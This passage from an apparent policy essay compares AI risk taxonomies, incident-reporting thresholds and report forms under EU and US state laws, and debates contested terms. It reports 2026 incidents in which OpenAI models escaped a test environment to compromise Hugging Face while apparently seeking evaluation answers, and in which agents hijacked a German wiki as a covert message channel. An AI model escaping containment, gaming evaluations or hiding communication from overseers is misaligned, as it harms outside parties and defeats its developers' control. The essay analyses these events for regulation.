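The published accounts of Nexus and Eticas don't report how often their mappings are right. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to an online demonstration and positive informal feedback. These suggest interest in the tool, but they don't show whether "violent crimes" belongs with "sensitive information disclosure".

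Eticas's own auditors made its mappings by hand. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the mappings tentative and don't report that a second team repeated them independently. They tested their audit method on a public benchmark, where it turned measurements of leaked personal data into a grade. The test shows that the procedure runs from start to finish, but the result would have been the same if every mapping to an outside framework had been wrong.

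The confidence score in SSSOM is no substitute for such a test. In the standard's own example, somebody mapped a food company's "apple" to "apple (whole)" in a public vocabulary and recorded a confidence of 0.95. That score would mean more if somebody had checked a few hundred mappings scored 0.95 and found that about 95% of them were correct.

A first test would take little work. AILuminate has 12 hazard categories, and the version of the AI Risk Atlas that IBM uses for its mapping guide has 67 risks, which makes 804 pairs. Two people who knew both lists could independently choose a mapping type, or none, for every pair. Their agreement would show how much the types depend on who assigns them. IBM could then run its embedding and language-model methods on the same pairs and count the good mappings they missed and the bad ones they proposed. The results for exact matches would matter most,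 since those are the mappings that software chains together.

Such a test would still leave out the risks that frontier developers track. The frameworks that IBM names for Nexus and the 18 that Eticas maps include neither the developers' safety policies nor the EU's code of practice. Someone would have to write a mapping between OpenAI's "cyber offense" and the EU's "cyber offence" before anyone could test it.

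## The case for legal tests and report forms over category names

A correct mapping between OpenAI's "cyber offense" and the EU's "cyber offence" would help people find the same kind of risk in two documents. But the AI Office, the EU body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, could not use it to determine whether OpenAI had to report a particular attack. That depends on legal conditions and the facts they refer to, such as whom the attack harmed, how badly, and which model carried it out. On this view, developers and regulators should put much more effort into clear legal tests and good report forms than into naming risks.

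One event has tested this position. In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI believes the models were looking for the answers to the evaluation.

### A matching category and no duty to report

Categories for this event are fairly easy to find, but a regulator couldn't tell from any of them what to do next. OpenAI could file it under loss of control, NIST's "information security" category would cover it, and the MIT repository has a subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals.

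Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, an event can match a category of dangerous conduct without meeting the legal definition of a "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines that risk partly by three kinds of model conduct: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of the developer or user. The Hugging Face event seems to match the last two. But the definition also requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and the event fell far short of that. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the event below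 the law's reporting threshold.

An incident database could correctly file the event under "autonomous cyberattack" even if a state agency correctly decided that the company didn't have to report the event to it. A category usually covers only the type of event, while a reporting threshold (the legal conditions an event must meet before a company has to report it) also takes into account the event's consequences and setting.

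### The reporting rules in the EU and three US states

The table compares the rules for developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

| Rule | What developers must report | Harm required | Deadline | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents" | Death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property | Without undue delay | Disputed |
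| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | For the longer deadline, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 days for serious harm | Disputed, as under the Act |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, but none if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Included, except deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it |
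| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for the most urgent incidents | Same as California |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws define a critical safety incident the same way, but their reporting duties differ. California developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York, according to the text published by the State Senate, developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has. A New York developer therefore can't postpone the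 deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. The recipients also differ. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, while Illinois developers must notify both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

The three laws could also diverge over time. New York's regulators can make rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

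### Why the event fell below California's threshold

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident by four alternatives. Written as a rule for software, in slightly shortened form, they look like this:

```text
report if
   (somebody accesses, changes or copies model weights without permission
       AND death or bodily injury results)
OR (harm results from a catastrophic risk)
OR (loss of control of a frontier model
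       AND death or bodily injury results)
OR (a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring
       AND this is outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior
       AND it shows materially increased catastrophic risk)
```

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these alternatives to the Hugging Face event and found that a duty to report was "far from clear" under all three state laws. The first three alternatives require actual harm of a kind nobody has reported. The remaining one, deception, applies only if every condition is met.

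The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen answers. But they may instead have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything, and Arnold and Llerena could not tell which from the public accounts they had in July. The condition about evaluations is easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, and apparently not an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Better autonomous hacking does make future disasters more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and an intrusion with limited financial damage is far less serious than 50 deaths.

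Small changes in wording matter in a test like this. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) summarises the loss-of-control alternative as covering "death or bodily injury, or loss of property", but the statute does not contain the words "or loss of property". If it did, OpenAI might have had to report the event, because the law counts intangible property as property and the intruder collected passwords and access keys. The name "loss of control" would be the same in both versions, so anyone who relied on the name, or on a reasonable-looking summary, could get the legal answer wrong.

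Few people defend this threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has criticised the decision to replace an earlier bill with a narrower law. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A precise test can be a bad one, but its precision let Wiener and OpenAI see which conditions to argue about.

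### Why lawyers disagree about the EU rules

OpenAI told the AI Office about the event. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it had to, for two separate reasons.

One dispute is whether the event caused the kind of harm that makes it a serious incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the AI Act's definition arguably excludes it, because nobody died or was injured and the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. OpenAI has also signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for such breaches. Lawyers can therefore reach opposite answers depending on whether they start from the Act's list of harms or from the guidelines and the code.

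The other dispute is whether the setting of the Hugging Face event puts it outside the reporting rules. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably does, whatever harm the event did. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the event reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

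Küsters's argument depends on whether the model was on the market, which few risk taxonomies record. That is not simple to establish here, because OpenAI attributed the attack to agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has described the model chiefly responsible as an internal research model that it never released. If Küsters is right about the law, the duty to report could depend on which model did what.

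In a separate incident, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another for two months. They stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm, but OpenAI filed an incident report. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. In a third case, the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

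A database could reasonably put all three under "AI security incident". Its users would usefully learn that OpenAI had a series of such incidents, but they could not tell why OpenAI notified the AI Office of one, filed a formal report on another and filed no report on the third, or whether it broke the law in any of them.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents, but the AI Office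 considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The answers should show whether a company could have prevented or noticed an escape, which is more useful to an investigator than an agreed name for the escape.

### Tests based on intent and tests based on results

Some legal tests avoid the difficulty that many risk lists have with attacks by AI agents acting alone. Under UK and EU data protection law, a company may have to report a personal data breach whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, because the definition of a breach depends on what happened to the data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) finds the analysis "unchanged, and deliberately so" when the intruder is an AI agent.

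The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with liability rather than reporting, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no one who clearly meets this condition.

Legal tests therefore do not necessarily handle new kinds of event better than category names do. They work well when the condition concerns results that an investigator can check. A condition about deception or intent raises the same questions as a category defined by either, and a company may be fined for answering them wrongly. Data protection law also has a narrow scope. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the rogue attacks that companies have reported did not expose personal data.

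### What happens if near misses count

Under a threshold based on harm, the authorities hear about a danger only after it has hurt someone. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring an independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, including near misses. Its other proposals include rules on which data developers must preserve, better ways to trace an AI agent to its developer, and legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

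*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a working definition of an incident as an event that led to real-world harm or could have done so. The attack on Hugging Face would count because it harmed another company. The German wiki would probably count as a near miss. But nearly every malfunction could have caused harm under slightly different circumstances, so a law would need to specify how close to causing harm an event has to come.

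Arnold and Llerena also object that the existing thresholds depend on questions that often only an investigation can answer, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Under the state laws, a developer has to answer these questions before anyone can tell whether it must file the report that might prompt the investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require reports on model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. They also suggest including events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, or that expose failures of safety or security.

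These proposals would make the law more useful, but they also weaken the case against shared categories. At present, "loss of control" matters in California's rule only when somebody dies or is injured, which is usually easier to establish than the loss of control. If lawmakers removed that condition, the duty to report would depend entirely on what "loss of control" means. Developers that read the term narrowly would report far less than those that read it broadly. The law would then need a definition, a note on what the term excludes, and some worked examples, all of which a good vocabulary entry contains.

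To address over-reporting, Arnold and Llerena would keep the ordinary report short and reserve heavier duties for narrower categories of event. They would also let companies combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports. This seems sensible, but an agency that received hundreds of short reports would still have to decide which to read first, and it could do so faster if every developer marked cyber incidents in the same way.

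### Report forms as an alternative to a thesaurus

A form can collect facts without requiring anyone to agree on a taxonomy of risk. California's SB 53 requires only the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a state portal where members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. A user who found that an agent had broken into a server could fill in this form without knowing any risk taxonomy.

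Reports to the AI Office contain more information than California's. In November 2025, the Commission published a template and guidance for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, sets out the information developers must provide, which allows a comparison with California.

| Question | California's form | Report to the AI Office |
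|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Date | Start and end dates, or the best estimates |
| Whom did it harm, and how? | Only if the description mentions it | Resulting harm, and the victim or affected group |
| What happened? | Short description | Chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly |
| Which model was involved? | Only whether the incident was associated with internal use | The model, and the available evidence of its involvement |
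| What has the developer done? | No separate item | Its response, and its recommendations to the authorities |
| Why did it happen? | No separate item | Root cause, including the model's outputs and what contributed to them |

For the Hugging Face event, California's form would show that something happened during internal use. The EU report would also have to explain which of the two models did what and how they got out. A regulator could use those answers to check several legal conditions at once.

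The chain of events also matters because the harm may come several steps after the AI system's mistake. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, under the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, causation is direct if the harm would not have happened but for the AI system. The guidance's example of indirect causation is a physician who relies on an AI system's wrong analysis of a medical image and makes a wrong diagnosis. The category "misdiagnosis" would also fit a case in which the physician ignored the AI system and made the mistake alone, so only an account of what happened can show whether the system contributed.

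The OECD's 2024 definitions distinguish an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. They set no minimum amount of damage for an ordinary incident, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework so that countries could collect comparable reports under different laws. It has 29 criteria, fewer than half of them mandatory. A government could require the mandatory criteria and let whoever has the information supply the rest.

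Agreement has been slow. In July 2025, more than a year after the OECD published a definition of an AI incident, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on one. California enacted SB 53 that September with a much narrower definition and a four-item report form. A form seems easier to share than a threshold, but legislators have so far shared little of either across borders.

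The OECD's approach is also not a complete alternative to controlled vocabularies, since a form with a field for the economic sector still needs a list of sectors. The OECD's older framework for classifying AI systems considers people and planet, economic context, data and input, the model, and its task and output. Golpayegani and colleagues note that it includes taxonomies for its criteria, and for this reason they discuss it alongside the taxonomies of the incident databases.

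### Rules that test whether a system is high-risk

Some legal tests are regular enough for software to help apply them. Golpayegani and colleagues required AIRO and VAIR to answer four groups of questions, one of which was about identifying high-risk systems under the AI Act. Their test combines five concepts: the system's domain of use, its purpose, its capability, its deployer, and the people it affects.

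For Uber's Real Time ID check, which could cost drivers their contracts, a simplified rule for the relevant clause of the Act needs only three of the five:

```text
IF   the domain is employment
AND  the purpose is to decide whether to end a work contract
AND  the people affected are workers
THEN flag the system under Annex III, point 4(b)
```

The deployer matters for other clauses, such as those on law enforcement. The legal result depends on a combination of factors, so no single category could determine it, however well defined.

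This is probably the best technical argument for preferring rules to names. A company with hundreds of systems could apply the rules to its inventory and send only the flagged systems to a lawyer. An auditor could read the rules, rerun them, and see which condition led to each result. If a system only had a "high-risk" label, the auditor would have to trust whoever assigned it.

A person still has to apply the rule's exceptions. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed areas may escape the high-risk classification if it does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software can include a question about the exception, but a person has to judge whether a risk is "significant" rather than copy the answer from a record. Somebody also has to check whether the rules still match the law each time it changes. Golpayegani and colleagues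 worked through seven versions of the Act between its proposal in 2021 and its publication in 2024, and amendments entered into force in July 2026. The Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses.

The rule works only if the record uses the same categories as the rule. If Uber's staff gave the system's purpose as "keeping accounts secure" and left out the part about contracts, the software would find no match and would not flag the system. The result depends on three categories from a controlled vocabulary, so any disagreement about those categories affects the result.

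### What tests and forms still need from a vocabulary

The legal tests also depend on categories, though less obviously. SB 53 defines "model weight", "property" and "deploy", but not "loss of control", "cyberattack" or "deceptive techniques", so anyone applying the tests has to decide what those terms mean. If one developer counts a model as out of control only when it resists being switched off, and another counts any agent that leaves its test environment, they are in practice applying different tests.

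A shared vocabulary could help most with the facts that several tests use. For the Hugging Face event, these might look as follows.

| Field | Value for this event | Where the value matters |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | None reported | California's alternatives for model weights and loss of control |
| Damage to property | Limited | California's $1 billion threshold; the EU's "serious harm to property" |
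| Setting | Internal evaluation | The EU's exclusion for testing; California's exception for evaluations that elicit deception |
| Market status of the main model | Unreleased | The EU's duty to report |
| Deception of the developer | Disputed | California's alternative for deception |
| Human instruction to attack | None reported | US computer fraud law; not needed for a data breach |

OpenAI could fill in these fields once, and lawyers in Sacramento and Brussels could each apply their own test to the same record. "Internal evaluation" and "unreleased" are much easier to define than "loss of control", and developers could agree on them without settling any of the legal disputes. This vocabulary would be less ambitious than a full taxonomy of AI risks, because it would describe the circumstances of an event and leave each legislature to decide which ones matter.

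Incident reports have to be sorted into categories before anyone can total them. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports, which describe incidents in short and plain statements, are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may see only the totals. If the office sorts the reports into its own groups without publishing definitions, readers will not know whether an escape from a test environment is counted under cyberattack, loss of control or both. The office could avoid this by citing a published concept for each group, or at least the numbered paragraph of the law under which each incident qualified.

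Those numbered paragraphs would be a good start for a vocabulary of thresholds. A publisher could create one SKOS concept for each alternative in SB 53, attach the paragraph number as its notation, and copy the legal wording into its definition. DPV already does something similar for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The publisher could then record where two laws differ:

- **California and New York, "critical safety incident":** an exact match for searching, since the definitions are the same, with separate fields for the deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours.
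- **California's "loss of control" alternative and the EU's "serious harm to health":** a related match, since California includes minor injuries, while the EU's category also covers harm from a model that is under control.
- **California's deception alternative and the EU's list of harms:** no equivalent, since California requires no actual harm.

Such a table would have kept anyone from assuming that OpenAI's notice in the EU implied a duty under California law, but it would not have helped OpenAI determine whether its models had deceived it.

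A vocabulary's editors also cannot decide that one report may replace another. SB 53 gives that power to the Office of Emergency Services, which may designate federal rules whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent" to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rules, and then follows them, also complies with California's reporting rules. SKOS mappings do not establish this kind of legal equivalence. If the office makes such a designation, an editor could record it as a special type of mapping and cite the regulation as the justification, so that an auditor could see who decided the two duties were equivalent, and when.

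## The case that the terms are too contested to standardise

California's Office of Emergency Services can declare two reporting duties equivalent, but nobody has comparable authority over the meaning of "AI safety". A sceptic could conclude that a shared vocabulary is premature. Categories help determine what counts as a harm and who has to deal with it, so companies and governments that disagree about these questions will also disagree about the terms. They would need a political agreement before an editor could record shared definitions.

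Suppose a hiring system rejects more women than men. The case looks like a matter for an equality regulator if it is filed under "discrimination", but a job for the company's engineers if it is filed under "model error". The heading affects who finds the case and who feels responsible for it, even though it doesn't change the law.

Sociologists have studied this effect in much older vocabularies. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) argues that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". Its main example is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which governments use to record illnesses and causes of death. By 1930, international statisticians treated an adult's death from starvation as a misfortune but a child's as homicide, so only the child's death implied that somebody was to blame.

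Bowker and Star also describe a dispute over the US census. In 1997 the government decided to let people choose more than one race on its forms. People who identified as multiracial marched on Washington over the issue, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they feared losing distinctions that policy relied on.

But the same book contains good evidence against the sceptic. Bowker and Star found that in over a hundred years there had never been a consensus about disease categories, yet health officials used the ICD throughout, revising it about once a decade. For one group of lymphomas (cancers of the lymphatic system), the tenth edition uses a compromise set of names and lists the names from rival schemes in its index, with a warning that they don't always have exact equivalents. A thesaurus does much the same with alternative labels. Governments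 had to track epidemics across borders, and they accepted categories that many doctors disputed. The claim that agreement must come first is therefore too strong, although people may apply a disputed list unevenly. Bowker and Star report that ICD codes often reflect local expectations, for example that few people in Japan have heart attacks.

### Contested concepts and confused terms

Some disputes over a word continue even after people notice that they are using it for two different things. The philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain these disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956).

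Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or referee, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call it "the champions". They know that the other supporters disagree, and they try to win them over. Counting knocked-down pins wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what it means to play well. Gallie thinks "democracy" works in a similar way. Some people put the majority's power to remove a government first, others equal access to office, and others citizens' active participation.

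Five conditions define such a concept. It expresses approval of an achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders. What counts as success can change unpredictably. Finally, each side knows that others contest its use of the word and defends that use against theirs.

Gallie then considers an objection that matters a great deal for a thesaurus. The supporters may simply be confused because "champions" covers two concepts, the best fast bowlers and the best straight bowlers, and separating them would end the argument. Gallie replies with two further conditions. All sides must take their idea of the game from a shared original, or "exemplar", and their competition must plausibly help to maintain or improve what the exemplar achieved. Where these conditions hold, the supporters of the fast team won't accept the title "champions (speed)",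 because they believe their team is playing the common game best.

A SKOS editor can therefore deal with a confused term by creating two concepts, but this won't satisfy the users of an essentially contested one. "AI safety" meets Gallie's first five conditions fairly well. It is a term of approval that covers reliability, fair treatment, protection from misuse and human control, and people rank these differently. It fits the exemplar condition less well, since AI has no original safe system that everybody wants to imitate. Gallie admits that "art" doesn't fit it neatly either.

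People may argue about the limits of most terms in a list of AI risks, such as "cyber misuse" or "data poisoning", but nobody competes to have their own conduct recognised as an example of them. Gallie's argument applies best to a few headings near the top of a vocabulary, such as "safety", "fairness" and "trustworthiness". Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, finds that the obscurity of Gallie's thesis has contributed to diverging interpretations of it, so even for these headings, calling a term "essentially contested" doesn't by itself prove that nobody can standardise it.

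### Three definitions of "risk"

"Risk", the most basic word in the vocabulary, already has at least three meanings. Golpayegani and colleagues compared the definition in the EU AI Act with the one in ISO 31073, the risk management vocabulary, and then wrote their own for AIRO.

| | EU AI Act | ISO 31073 | AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What risk is | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | A state of uncertainty about an AI system that could cause harm |
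| Which effects count | Negative | Negative, positive or both | Negative |
| Main concern | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | The organisation's objectives | Effects on individuals, groups, society and the environment, as well as on objectives |

Consider an invented recruitment agency that uses AI to screen 20,000 applicants a year. The system misunderstands some accents and wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 400 people. The agency still fills every vacancy because it has plenty of other good applicants. If its objectives are to fill vacancies quickly and cheaply, the errors have almost no effect on them, and the agency could rate the system as low-risk under ISO 31073. Under the Act's definition, the same errors are frequent and serious, because hundreds of people lose a fair chance of work. (The Act also includes recruitment systems in its list of high-risk uses, so the agency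 couldn't rely on its own rating.)

Conversely, a furniture company might use AI to forecast its orders, with a 30% chance of losing €10 million and a 30% chance of gaining as much. This is a large risk under ISO 31073, which counts the possible gain as well as the loss. Under the Act, it is hardly a risk unless the losses endanger people's health, safety or rights.

The agency could narrow the gap by making fair treatment one of its objectives. The impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires would also help. But a company that chooses its own objectives can decide how much weight to give the applicants, whereas the Act starts from harm to the applicants.

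AIRO's definition is a sensible attempt to record effects on objectives and people together. But a company using AIRO has to keep track of three definitions instead of the two in the official sources.

No two of the three definitions are an exact match. The Act's "risk" isn't simply a narrower version of ISO's, because the rejected applicants may fall outside the agency's objectives. An editor should give each definition its own concept and record the overlap as a related match or, at most, a close match.

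By Gallie's test, "risk" looks more like a confused term than a contested one. An insurer can use ISO's definition and a regulator can use the Act's without either persuading the other. A real conflict arises when both definitions could serve the same purpose and someone has to choose between them. For example, if a European standard for complying with the Act covered only the danger to the company, it could lead the company to neglect the people the Act protects.

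### Disputes over where a term stops

"Systemic risk" has several meanings. Banking regulators use it for the danger that one failure will spread through the financial system. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it for harms connected with the largest online platforms and search engines, such as harms to elections or children. The AI Act reserves it for risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Few people insist that only one meaning is correct, so defining three concepts, each with its own scope note, would remove most of the confusion.

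"Catastrophic risk" is harder to standardise because the disagreement is about where to set the threshold. California's is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger that could kill 200 people would meet California's threshold but not that edition's. Anthropic's scaling policy sets no numerical threshold.

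A vocabulary can record each limit accurately, which would help readers who assume that the companies and the law mean the same thing. But its editor can't choose a common limit on technical grounds alone. A lower one would bring more dangers within the rules and cost developers more, so legislators and companies have to bargain over it.

The parties disagree about what type of event counts as "loss of control", as well as how large it must be. OpenAI's definition includes models that evade the controls of their developer or user. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which a group of experts wrote for governments, reserved the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 could fit OpenAI's definition, but it wouldn't fit the report's if OpenAI could still shut the models down. A developer in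 that position has a reason to prefer the narrower meaning, while a campaigner for stricter rules may prefer the broader one.

### When governments change the words

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

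Both bodies kept a role in testing models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. The new names reflect a change in what their governments want to emphasise, but a vocabulary could have kept the same identifier for the concept "AI-assisted cyberattack" throughout. The concept "AI safety" would have been much harder to maintain. A vocabulary that placed discrimination under "safety" would no longer match either government's priorities. Replacing "safety" with "security" wouldn't solve the problem, because engineers often use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack.

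The White House went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, calling for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. By mid-2026 NIST was revising the framework, according to Dhiman, while the 2023 text was still in force as voluntary guidance.

Three areas in NIST's companion profile for generative AI ("information integrity", "harmful bias and homogenization" and "environmental impacts") overlap with the topics the White House wanted to remove, although harmful bias is not the same as a diversity policy. If NIST dropped the environmental category from the profile as well, IBM's exact match between that category and its own "impact on the environment" would point to a category NIST no longer recognised.

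Changes to a voluntary document can also affect legal duties. Dhiman reports that Colorado's original AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, let companies base a defence on following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Under such a law, deleting a passage about bias could change what a company has to do to defend itself, so people who care about bias have reason to fight over the wording.

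### The "Illegal aliens" heading

Librarians have already had a dispute of this kind. The Library of Congress maintains a controlled vocabulary of subject headings that thousands of other libraries use. It created the heading "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). Melissa Padilla, a student at Dartmouth College, kept coming across the phrase while doing research, and in 2014 Padilla's student group asked the Library to stop using it.

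The Library turned down a proposal to change the heading "Illegal aliens" that year. In January 2016 the American Library Association adopted a resolution on the subject, and on 22 March the Library announced that it would make the change after all. The Library explained in its summary, which beSpacific's *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading “Illegal Aliens”* reproduces, that people often misunderstood "aliens" and that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative. "Noncitizens" would replace "Aliens", and cataloguers would assign "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" together in place of "Illegal aliens". The Washington Times (2016) reported that the Library wanted to name the act of living somewhere without authorisation instead of describing the people as illegal.

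To stop using the term "illegal aliens", cataloguers would have to revise about 6,900 records, according to Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016), but C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* describes the change as part of a routine proposal to update nearly 100 outmoded headings.

Within weeks, Diane Black, a Republican representative from Tennessee, introduced a bill to stop it. The Harvard Gazette quotes Black's complaint that the Library was "trading common-sense language for sanitized political-speak". The bill never got beyond its first committee, but Republicans could also put pressure on the Library through the bill that funded it.

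In its report on that bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2016) instructed the Library, "to the extent practicable", to keep "certain subject headings that reflect terminology used in title 8" of the United States Code, which contains federal immigration law. The instruction didn't mention "illegal aliens", but everyone involved knew which headings it was about. On 17 May, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, proposed deleting the instruction. The committee rejected her amendment by 25 votes to 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*.

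Members of Congress had also written to the acting Librarian, David Mao, the day before the vote to demand the old heading back. The Library then published a tentative list of the changes with a survey for public comments (infoDOCKET, 2016). On 9 June, Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, objected in the House that the report forced the Library to keep using a derogatory term (Congressional Record, 2016). The House passed the funding bill the next day by 233 to 175.

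That bill never became law, yet the Library left the heading in place for another five years. Congress later required the Library to publish its process for changing headings and to allow comments from stakeholders, including the "congressional community". Some libraries made their own changes in the meantime. Harvard's library stopped using "illegal alien" and promised further local changes where the national process failed.

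The Library finally announced the replacement on 12 November 2021, according to the American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive ‘Illegal aliens’ Subject Headings* (2021). The new combination was "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", which kept the word "illegal" but applied it to immigration. The US Government Publishing Office's notice *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”* credits the change to years of advocacy by libraries and other communities.

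Each side had an argument that a vocabulary editor would normally take seriously. Black's allies could point to the wording of the law, and the students could point to a change in ordinary usage and to the people the term insulted. No rule about labels could determine which argument should win. The dispute also went beyond labels, because one category had become a combination of two. In SKOS, "Illegal aliens" could have a broad match in "Noncitizens" and a related match in "Illegal immigration", but SKOS has no standard mapping from one concept to a combination of two others.

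Still, the case is weak evidence that contested terms make a shared vocabulary impossible. Congress delayed the change to one small part of the vocabulary, which is a serious problem, but libraries went on using thousands of other headings and readers could still find the 6,900 records.

Political pressure can also speed up changes. In March 2025 the Library renamed its headings for the Gulf of Mexico and Denali after presidential orders. A committee of the American Library Association protested that "political concerns" had replaced literary warrant, the principle that headings should follow the terms in published works. In its letter, reproduced by Stephen's Lighthouse, the committee noted that "Gulf of America" was less than a month old when the Library proposed it. The Library has long relied on a federal database for place names, as Everybody's Libraries explains. A federal board normally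 decides the names, but presidents and Congress have sometimes intervened, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026).

A similar order renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" in 2026, and the Library changed its heading again. Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026) reports that Canada's national library responded this time, telling its staff in September to replace the American heading with its own, "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)".

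### Keeping rival definitions in one vocabulary

People who favour SKOS can reply that it doesn't require everyone to agree on a definition. Bowker and Star provide some support for this with their idea of a "boundary object", something that several communities share loosely while each of them uses it in a more exact way. They also recommend classifications that keep visible traces of how people made them. An editor could do both for "loss of control" by giving each meaning its own concept:

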